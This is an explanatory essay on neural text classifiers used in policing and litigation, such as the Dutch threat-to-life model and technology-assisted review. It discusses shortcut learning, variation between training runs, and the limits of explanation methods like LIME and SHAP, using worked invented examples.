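# The limits of explaining neural text classifiers used in legal and investigative work

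## Neural text classifiers and where they are used in evidence work

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. An email spam filter is a familiar example. Police forces use classifiers to find threats among intercepted messages, and parties to lawsuits use them to find the documents they must hand over. Older classifiers mostly counted words. Many recent ones are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings (weights) adjusted during training. The dominant design for text is the transformer, introduced in 2017. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is still a common base for classifiers, and the large language models behind chatbots are also transformers.

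### From a message to a score

In an invented example, a classifier that scores messages for threats to life gives the message "he sleeps tonight" a score of 0.90. Criminals might use these words to announce a killing, while parents might use them about a baby.

The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This message has three, or four if "sleeps" splits in two, and a BERT-type model adds a marker at each end. The program then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in BERT's standard version), and adds information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "sleeps" is the same whether the sender means rest or death.

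Context comes in through attention. In each layer the model computes three new vectors from every token's current one: a query, a key and a value. How much token *i* draws on token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights for any one token add up to 1. The layer blends the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the token's own vector. Suppose, with invented figures, that "sleeps" takes 0.40 of its update from itself, 0.35 from "tonight", 0.15 from "he" and the rest from the two markers. Its vector now includes some information about who sleeps and when. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results. Standard BERT has 12 such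 layers, each with 12 parallel attention calculations. BERT also uses the words on both sides of a token at once. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) contrasts this with earlier models that read in one direction.

After the last layer, the classifier usually keeps only the opening marker's vector, which by then has drawn on every other token. It multiplies that vector by a final set of weights to get one number, *z*, and converts *z* to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A *z* of about 2.2 gives the invented message its score of 0.90. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used this arrangement on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with ten scores per judgment, one for each provision the state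 might have breached.

The program flags a message only if its score reaches a threshold that someone has set. For example, it might flag "he sleeps tonight" at a hypothetical threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.95. El Kacemi and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each provision, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, because a fixed threshold of 0.5 missed nearly all the cases under the rarest provisions. A score of 0.90 does not by itself mean that nine in ten messages with that score are real threats.

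### Systems that score and systems that answer

The classifier just described is a fine-tuned encoder that outputs only a numerical score. Its developers take a general model such as BERT, which has already learned patterns in language from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples of one task. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights until its scores for the examples are close to their labels.

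The newer alternative is to give a large language model a written instruction (a prompt) that defines the category, followed by the text, and ask for a verdict. The model answers in words, one token at a time, and can add its reasons if the prompt asks for them. It can also write a figure such as "0.90", but it generates that figure in the same way as the words around it, so the figure is not equivalent to the output of a sigmoid, even when the two look identical.

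Researchers from the Korean National Police Agency tried the prompted approach on more than 140,000 messages from phones seized in drug investigations, according to a British police-science magazine article, *Innovations in Natural Language Processing*. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all since superseded, to separate talk about actual drugs from figurative uses of the same words. Speed was much of the attraction, since South Korean police have 36 hours to apply for an arrest warrant.

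Size alone does not determine which group a system belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three large language models to output only a class, without an explanation. On one test set with roughly equal numbers of threatening and harmless texts, the best of the three classified 93% correctly, compared with 79% for BERT and 77% for a method that weighs the words in a text but ignores their order. The researchers had only 915 threatening texts, 606 of them from a hate-speech collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models would classify coded messages between criminals.

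A trained classifier that ranks documents by score lets its user set the threshold anywhere. Prompted systems tend to offer fewer choices of threshold. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) examined a commercial tool that sorts documents into grades such as "responsive" and "highly responsive". They found two workable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, but no principled way to choose between them.

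### Text that the model never reads

BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and BERT has learned positions only up to that limit. Developers may set the limit lower. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, cut every text at 128 tokens.

This limit is severe for legal documents. El Kacemi and colleagues used a corpus of 11,000 Strasbourg judgments, about 80% of which exceeded 512 tokens. For those, the model received only the first 256 tokens and the last 256. A word makes at least one token, so the model received at most slightly more than half of the median training document, which had 984 words, and less than 2% of the longest, which had 35,416. Keeping both ends of long legal documents has worked better on average than keeping only the beginning, but in a particular case the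 decisive paragraph may be in the part the program removed, and would then have no influence on the score.

When a document is too long for a classifier, developers can split it, score the pieces and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest. This covers every passage but can miss a meaning that depends on two distant passages. Current large language models accept far longer inputs, often a whole judgment, but the software around them may still shorten or divide documents first. Anyone examining a classification needs both the original document and the exact text that entered the model.

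Chat messages have the opposite problem. A message like "He sleeps tonight" fits easily, but its meaning can depend on earlier messages. If the invented classifier takes messages one at a time, its score of 0.90 doesn't take into account an earlier line about the baby's fever. Some tools work on longer stretches of text for this reason. DRAGON-Spotter, which Swansea University developed to detect the grooming of children online, scores the whole conversation between the suspect and the child.

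### The Dutch threat-to-life model

Since April 2020, the Dutch police have used a classifier of this sort from the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the forensic laboratory of the Ministry of Justice and Security. Its first large-scale use was on messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that criminal groups used to deal drugs and plan murders. French investigators placed an implant on an EncroChat server in Roubaix and shared live messages with the Dutch from 1 April 2020. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* reports at least 25 million messages, while *NFI model filtert doodsbedreigingen uit criminele chats*, a Dutch trade-press report in Security Management, puts the total at about 20 million. Either total was too large for any team to read in time to warn potential victims.

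The NFI adapted the model from a network that its data analysts had built in late 2019 to find drug talk in large volumes of messages. They had trained that network first on web pages and newspaper articles, to learn general language, and then on messages from suspected criminals, to learn how such people write. To adapt it to threats, they listed signal words, including "dead", "sleep", "dolls", "pop off" and "disappear". Since a word like "sleep" is usually innocent, police officers labelled the messages found with these words as threatening or non-threatening, and the NFI trained the model on tens of thousands of such sentences. Europol helped with similar word lists in French and English. Once the model was in use, results that officers had checked and labelled were added to the training data.

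The model learned to reproduce police officers' judgments of short messages, so its scores reflect those judgments rather than what the senders intended. The training sentences were selected using signal words, so the model learned mostly from sentences that contained them. A threat in new slang, without any signal words, is less like anything it saw in training. Feedback from officers may not fix this, because if they check only the messages the model ranks highly, they will never correct it on the threats it misses.

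The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and people decide whether to act. It ranked new messages in near real time, according to den Bruinen and Coumans (2025) in *Landschap schets*, a collection of case studies for the Dutch justice ministry. By July 2020 Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that they were in danger. EuroPython's *Threat to Life* (2023), the abstract of a talk about the model, says "dozens" of potential victims were warned. These are serious results, but the counts don't measure how many threats the model missed, or how many of the same messages a plain word search would have found. Investigators at Europol triaged the EncroChat material with keyword searches, and Britain's National Crime Agency, which did not have the Dutch tool, reported some 200 threats to life averted by July 2020.

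The model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Threat To Life model*, was last changed in December 2025 and lists the system as still in use. The entry describes the model's sensitivity as an advantage because it can recognise even a harmless-looking word such as "sleep" as a threat. It also states that the model "can sometimes have blind spots", meaning it may miss threatening messages and raise false alarms. The entry gives no error rates, and its impact assessment field is empty. The technical description mentions only a "language model" trained on labelled examples, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the system is a BERT-type encoder or how much of the surrounding conversation it takes in.

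Den Bruinen and Coumans, who drew on interviews with the NFI, asked whether the AI in each of their cases could be made transparent and explainable. In this case, they found that the underlying model remains partly opaque. Documentation, legal review and explanation tools, which they did not name, are meant to contain that risk.

### Other classifiers in police and legal work

Since December 2023 the Dutch police have also used a set of models that sort records by theme, listed in the Algorithm Register as *Text classification for undermining themes*. "Undermining" translates the Dutch term for organised crime that damages public life. Officers used to find relevant records by keyword. Now the models, trained on records that officers marked as relevant or not, rank the records, and officers choose which to open. The safeguards are more specific than those for the threat model: users see an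 explanation with each result and can switch the suggestions off, certain words are excluded from the models on ethical grounds, and the police log which version made each prediction. The entry does not specify whether the models are neural.

In civil litigation the main application is technology-assisted review (TAR), which uses a classifier to find the documents a party must disclose. Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) describes the usual form, in which lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and an algorithm learns from those labels to pick out the likely relevant ones among thousands or millions of others. Much TAR still uses simpler methods than transformers, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) that generative AI is now in regular use for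 this work. Another firm, Arnold & Porter, regards it in *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) as another tool in an unchanged workflow of scoping, training, classifying and validating. That describes the steps fairly but omits a difference in control that Cormack and Grossman found. The user of a trained classifier could choose among many thresholds, while the user of the prompted tool could choose between only two.

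Examiners use authorship comparison to investigate who wrote a text. The NFI's *New discipline can reveal the identity of writers* (2024) describes a case in which an accountant seemed to have hanged himself after emailing an explanation for a transfer of thousands of euros. The examiners compared the email with hundreds of others by the three people who could have written it. They counted very common words, such as articles and pronouns, whose frequency varies between writers and is hard to fake, while linguists looked for peculiarities of spelling and punctuation. The statistical analysis used word counts and no neural network, and another expert could redo the count. Neural models can perform the same comparison, but an expert can check less of their work by counting.

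Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a machine produced a passage. Some are encoders fine-tuned on samples of human and machine text. Others measure how predictable the passage is to a language model, on the theory that machine text is more predictable. The output is a score, which may matter when a party disputes that a witness wrote his own statement.

### Triage, selection and evidence

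How much justification a classifier needs depends on how people use its output. The threat-to-life model and the theme models are used for triage, where their scores determine which messages people read. An officer who opens a flagged message judges the message itself, and if the case reaches court the message is the exhibit, so nobody need rely on the score again. A false alarm only wastes reading time, unless the officer defers to the score. A missed threat is more serious and is likely to go unnoticed, because it stays among millions of messages that nobody opens. Under the rule that the NFI (2026) describes in its annual report for all such tools, the human expert stays in charge and checks the information that the AI generates. This rule covers the messages the model flags, but it does little for a person named in a message that scored 0.05 and was never opened.

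Technology-assisted review (TAR) can serve for triage, where lawyers decide which of the tool's findings are relevant, or for selection, where the tool's output settles which documents one side discloses. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. When junior lawyers reviewed what an established machine-learning tool had found and had the final say, the process captured 64% of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant. When everything the tool had found was counted as selected, the figure was 97%, though the tool had by then put forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. A headline comparison had made a generative tool look far better than this one, but it compared the generative tool used for selection with the established tool used for triage.

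When a classifier selects documents, the opposing party never sees what it left out and has to rely on measurement, which suits this task. Courts have accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) for more than a decade. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) attributes this to the nature of the task, since the set of documents is fixed, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

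None of that applies when the output is itself offered as proof. The court had to decide who wrote a single text, the accountant's email, and it relied on the NFI's comparison to conclude that the defendant had. The case also included his DNA in the knot of the rope, and he was sentenced to 16 years for manslaughter. If a prosecutor offered the invented 0.90 to show that the sender of "he sleeps tonight" was planning a murder, the score would likewise have to support a conclusion about a single message. A good average over thousands of other messages would not show whether this one was among the errors.

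A tool used for one purpose can also come to be used for another. The magazine article on policing lists the uses of DRAGON-Spotter together, from setting the order in which police process cases to "strengthening existing cases". Setting the order requires only that the worst conversations tend to rank near the top, but strengthening a case against a named suspect requires a reason to trust the score for his specific conversation.

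## Why it is hard to say what a classification rests on

A lawyer who asks what a classification rests on may mean several different things. Take the invented message "he sleeps tonight", which the invented threat classifier scored 0.90. The lawyer may want to know:

- which words in the message changed the score,
- what general pattern the model learned,
- which training examples taught it that pattern, or
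- whether the result is justified.

An examiner can test how the words affect the score by editing the message and running it again. Suppose that replacing "sleeps" with "eats" lowers the invented score from 0.90 to 0.15. The word clearly mattered, but the drop could occur whether the model recognises a coded death threat or flags anything containing "sleep". To tell which, the examiner needs many other messages, including ordinary ones from parents about babies. If most of the ordinary messages also score high, the model has learned something much cruder than criminal slang.

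Finding out where the pattern came from requires the training data. For the Dutch threat model, the examiner would want the signal-word sentences, the police officers' labels and the instructions the officers worked from. Similar sentences in the training set suggest a source without proving it. Proving it would require training a second model without those sentences. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) work for Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be explainable. Their system, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, retrieves training texts that resemble an output, but they do not claim that those texts caused the output.

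Whether the result is justified depends mostly on facts outside the model, such as who sent the message, what was in the earlier messages, and how often the classifier is wrong about similar messages. The sender might be planning a murder even if the model flagged the message only because it was short. A model that handles slang well might still wrongly flag a message from a tired parent. Much explanation software deals only with the words in the message, so a party can give an accurate answer about them without helping the court with the question it has to decide.

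### Words that matter only together

"Sleeps" and "tonight" are each harmless in most messages. If the invented classifier has detected a coded threat, its score of 0.90 depends on the combination, and there may be no true answer to how much of the score belongs to each word. Such interactions are normal in models that use attention, because by the last layer each token's vector also contains information from other words.

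*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested large language models prompted to detect hate speech. It used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, and changed only the group that each sentence named. One model, Hy4 Preview, did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", though it flagged the same sentence about each of the other six groups. Changing the group to "women" changed the result, but the word does not explain the miss without the rest of the sentence, because the same model flagged 295 of the 325 hateful statements about women.

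Many explanation tools present their results as a heat map that colours each word by its supposed importance. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states, but does not endorse, the assumption behind these displays, which is that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. Attribution methods have rules for dividing a joint effect between words, but these rules are conventions, and a different rule can give different numbers.

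### Information spread over many units

An expert with full access to the model could reproduce the 0.90 score exactly, because every weight is a known number and every step is ordinary arithmetic. Even without secrecy, though, the calculation would be very long, and its intermediate numbers would have no labels for what they represent.

A single number in a token's vector usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as "death" or "child". A model spreads each piece of information over many of the numbers, called units, and each unit helps represent many unrelated things. A BERT vector has 768 units. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coded reference to death raises unit 1 by 2 and unit 2 by 1, while a mention of a child raises unit 1 by 2 and lowers unit 2 by 1. An expert who sees only that unit 1 has risen by 2 cannot tell which of the two the change represents. Checking unit 2 as well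 would settle the question, but only because the example specifies how each concept changes the units. Nobody has that information for a real model, where the representation involves hundreds of units at every layer.

Madsen and colleagues point out that the standard training objective does not reward a model for forming representations that break down into meaningful parts. They have a commercial interest in this criticism because they sell the alternative, but it describes standard training correctly. They also warn that researchers can sometimes find information in a model's vectors even though the model does not use it. Finding "death" in the vectors for "he sleeps tonight" would therefore not show that it affected the score.

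### Shortcuts that survive training

During training, the program compares each score *s* with the label that a person gave the text and computes a penalty, called the loss. For a message labelled as a threat the usual loss is

$$-\ln(s)$$

and for a harmless one it is $-\ln(1-s)$. If officers had labelled the invented message a threat, a score of 0.90 would cost about 0.11 and a score of 0.50 about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down. The formula contains the score and the label and nothing about reasons, so a model that reaches 0.90 because threats in the training data happened to be short pays the same as one that reaches it by understanding the slang. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it is a shortcut.

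In the best-known demonstration, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They suspected that models were only checking whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That check gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

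Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Word overlap and two narrower versions of the same shortcut give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 pairs. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were nearly perfect where the shortcuts worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the shortcuts failed, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the only change was to swap subject and object, as with the doctor and the lawyer.

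The training data largely explain BERT's reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fitted the shortcut and only 261 went against it. About half of those 261 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence, which gave the model another easy cue. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. But when they left out the passive sentences for which "follows" was the right answer, BERT got every test example of that kind wrong. Its training data still included many passives with the opposite label, so it may have replaced the word-overlap shortcut with a different one.

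Larger models do better on HANS, but the weakness has not gone away. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each more than 60 times the size of standard BERT, after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92–93% on the ordinary test, but only 39% and 45% on the half of HANS where the shortcuts mislead, which is worse than guessing. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised these scores to about 50%. Training data can also make the weakness much worse. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained Llama-2-7B on machine-written examples chosen so that word overlap always gave the right label. The model's accuracy on examples where word overlap gives the wrong label then fell towards zero. Machine-written examples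 that were not selected this way did not have the consistent harmful effect that Zhang and Pavlick had expected.

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut may not reduce its reliance on another. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a model of similar design with stronger general training. On HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, RoBERTa scored 74% overall and BERT about 52%. On toxic comments, RoBERTa scored 56% and BERT 59% for the combination of identity group and label that each model handled worst. Better general training had weakened the reliance on word overlap but had not removed the link between naming a group and toxicity.

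The same paper shows why a suspicious pattern in the training data is only a reason to investigate, since a classifier may not use it. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the usual odds of carrying one particular label. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to edit such patterns out while keeping the meaning, and then checked whether the classifier's output changed. Removing this pattern barely changed the output of either model. Of the ten patterns they tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. An expert who had studied only the data would have concluded that both models used all ten.

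Prompted models, which need no labelled examples of the task, have shortcuts too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study did this to some degree. Haiku also did it on Reddit and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in conversations with chatbots. Private messages are full of "you", so anyone using such a model to look for hostility in a seized phone should check for this effect.

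### Equally accurate models that work differently

If a shortcut and a proper reason both give the right labels in training, chance may decide which one a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same general model and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

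On the ordinary test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so a buyer comparing test scores would have had no reason to prefer one to another. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, they ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%. On sentences with a phrase such as "behind the manager" in the middle, they ranged from 4% to 76%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the runs fell into two groups, one using sentence structure with some success and the other treating a sentence more or less as a bag of words.

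Even on the ordinary test, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and so differed on about one in fourteen. Agreement depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, and average agreement between two runs on the classification tasks ranged from about 68% to 98%. In one task, WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is close to what a threat classifier must determine about "sleeps". Accuracy on WiC varied by only about three percentage points between runs, but two runs gave different answers to 21% of the questions.

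A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform the same task with similar accuracy, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, describe how these models diverge in their predictions for individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the effect is prevalent in noisy prediction tasks such as forecasting reoffending. For a suspect, this can mean that a message was flagged by chance, and that a model from another run of the same training, which scored no worse on any published measure, would not have flagged it.

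Larger models seem to depend somewhat less on the random start of their training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, including a grammar test, models trained from different random starts split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that success becomes more likely as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. These studies cover general language models rather than finished classifiers, and the largest model in the 2026 paper had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards.

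Even commercial models released in 2026 can have similar accuracy but differ in how consistently they classify sentences about different groups. In Wang and Song's hate-speech tests, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences), at 0.959 and 0.953. Changing only the group named altered Hy4's classification on 10.5% of the hateful templates, but MiniMax's on only 0.9%.

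An explanation therefore applies only to the trained model it was made for. If the developer retrains the invented classifier next month and the new version also scores "he sleeps tonight" at 0.90, an explanation of the new score may be wrong about the old one.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't recognise a wrong explanation when they see one, which would make all these obstacles more serious. They distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people.

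For the invented score of 0.90, one heat map might highlight "sleeps" and "tonight", while another highlights "he" and the marker at the end of the message. If the model has learned to flag short messages that begin with a pronoun, the second map is closer to the truth. It is also more useful, because it would show the defence that the model relies on a shortcut. Nearly everyone would still prefer the first map, because it matches how a person would spot the threat.

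A lawyer who finds the first map convincing has compared it with her own idea of a threat, not with the model's calculation, which she hasn't seen and could not follow. She has learned that the explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to that calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. A party that tries several explanation methods and files the most persuasive result has selected for plausibility.

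The fact that users make better decisions when they see an explanation is also weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their decisions would improve, even though every display would give a false account of what the model did.

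Testing faithfulness means checking an explanation against the model's behaviour, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the score falls. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of text. Accuracy does not show how faithful an explanation is. El Kacemi and colleagues trained their classifier of Strasbourg judgments with an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its accuracy and fairness stayed about the same, but in all five training runs the words that the explanation method ranked highest became worse at reproducing the prediction by themselves. Shuffling the word pairs in the penalty had the same effect, so even an arbitrary change to training can make explanations less faithful without noticeably changing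 the test scores.

### The comparison with human experts

Human experts cannot fully explain their judgements either, as supporters of these tools sometimes point out. A police linguist who reads "he sleeps tonight" as a threat may have recognised it at once and come up with her reasons afterwards. Her account may describe how she reached her judgement no more faithfully than a bad heat map shows how a classifier reached its result. Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem, and a confident expert can be wrong and still come through it well.

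But cross-examination tests more than her account of her own thinking. Counsel can ask how many of this group's messages she has read, whether she saw the earlier line about the baby's fever, what the police told her before she started, and which innocent readings she considered. Counsel can also ask whether she would still call the message a threat if the sender had a newborn son. Her answer commits her to a general rule, which counsel can compare with her reports in other cases. She answers under oath, and she can concede a point or admit that the slang is new to her.

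A classifier that outputs only a score doesn't indicate when earlier messages were missing or when a message used slang absent from its training data, so someone else has to find that out. Its developer can testify about how the model was built and tested, but usually has no direct knowledge of why a particular message scored 0.90. However, a classifier can be tested on far more hypothetical cases than a witness could be asked about. The HANS test set, for example, contains 30,000.

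The bigger difference is that, before anyone asks a question, a court can safely assume more about how a person reads a sentence than about how a classifier does. McCoy and colleagues, in the study of 100 training runs, point out that people tend to arrive at similar rules of language even though they heard very different language as children. Three linguists averaged 97% on a portion of the HANS test. Ordinary online workers averaged 76%, but McCoy and colleagues found that they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. Had they relied on word overlap, they would have done better when it followed. Counsel therefore need not ask a linguist whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" means that the lawyer visited the doctor, but someone does need to check this with a classifier, even one that has passed its accuracy test.

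## Scoring how much each word contributed

Most explanation software is meant to show which words in a text changed its score. An explanation method gives each word or token a number, called an attribution, which a heat map shows as a colour. Some methods require only submitting texts to the classifier and reading the scores it returns. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call these methods model-agnostic, and call those that use the model's internal structure model-aware. In a dispute, an opposing expert without a copy of the model can use only model-agnostic methods.

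The invented message "he sleeps tonight" is short enough to work through by hand. If "he" always stays in place, there are only four versions of it. Suppose the invented classifier gives them these scores:

- "he": 0.05
- "he sleeps": 0.30
- "he tonight": 0.10
- "he sleeps tonight": 0.90

### Removing one word at a time

The most direct method deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records the fall in the score:

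$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of the full text and $f(x_{-i})$ is the score without word *i*. Deleting "sleeps" lowers the invented score from 0.90 to 0.10, so "sleeps" gets 0.80. Deleting only "tonight" lowers it to 0.30, so "tonight" gets 0.60. Researchers call this method leave-one-out or occlusion. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) notes that the results depend on how much text the analyst removes at a time and what, if anything, replaces it.

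The two numbers add up to 1.40, more than the score itself, because the words interact. Compared with "he" alone, "sleeps" adds 0.25 and "tonight" adds 0.05, so the full message would score 0.35 if the words acted independently. It scores 0.90, and the extra 0.55 appears only when both words are present. Removing one word at a time counts that 0.55 twice, once for each word.

The method has the opposite problem when two words or phrases provide the same evidence. If a message contained two plain death threats, deleting either one would leave the score high, so both would get attributions close to zero.

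### Fitting a simple formula with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula, in which each word adds a fixed amount whenever it is present.

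The fit chooses the formula *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*D* is the distance between the original text *x* and the copy *z*. The kernel width σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as *D* increases. The analyst chooses σ, the number of copies and the maximum number of words in the formula.

These settings change the scores. With equal weights on all four versions of the invented message, the fit gives "sleeps" 0.525 and "tonight" 0.325. With weights of 1 for the full message, 0.5 for each version missing one word and 0.1 for "he" alone, it gives 0.69 and 0.49. As the weight on "he" alone approaches zero, the scores approach 0.80 and 0.60, the same scores as removing one word at a time.

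A linear formula also can't reproduce the interaction. The equally weighted formula predicts 0.76 for the full message, but the classifier scores it at 0.90. The formula also predicts a score slightly below zero for "he". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model behaves this way. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result. If an examiner leaves this figure out, readers lack the easiest check on the heat map.

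For longer texts, LIME's results also depend on chance. A 30-word message has more than a billion versions, so LIME scores only a random sample of them. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME again with a different random seed, the number that starts the random choices, can produce different attributions for the same text and model.

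LIME can still expose a bad classifier that reaches high accuracy through a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, LIME highlighted words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

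### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values to bring several attribution methods together under the name SHAP.

The calculation adds the words in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the invented message, "sleeps" adds 0.25 if it comes before "tonight" and 0.80 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.525. "Tonight" adds 0.05 or 0.60, so its value is 0.325. For a text of *n* words, the general formula is

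$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$$

where *S* runs over every set of words that leaves out word *i*, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in *S* are present.

Unlike the removal figures, these two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the scores of 0.90 for the full message and 0.05 for "he" alone. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other reasonable requirements. One of these is that a word's value must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before in every combination. But the proof applies only after the analyst has decided how to calculate $v(S)$, the score for a text with words missing.

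The interaction of 0.55 is still missing from the list. The Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two words, but the resulting values don't show this. Suppose a second invented classifier scores "he sleeps" at 0.575 and "he tonight" at 0.375, with the other two scores unchanged. It adds a fixed amount for each word, with no interaction, yet its Shapley values are also 0.525 and 0.325. A court can't tell from SHAP values alone whether it is dealing with the first classifier, which might have learned a coded phrase, or the second, which only detects individual words.

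Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every combination of words. That takes about a million runs for 20 words, and each further word doubles the number. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, estimates the values from a sample of those combinations. It is a form of LIME whose weights force the formula to match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the version with every word missing.

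### Deleting a missing word or masking it

So far, a missing word has meant a deleted word. BERT also has a mask token, which stands for a hidden word. During its general training, BERT learned to guess the words behind such tokens. Suppose the analyst puts a mask token wherever a word is missing from the invented message, and gets the scores in the right-hand column:

| Words present besides "he" | Missing words deleted | Missing words masked |
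|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "Sleeps" only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "Tonight" only | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

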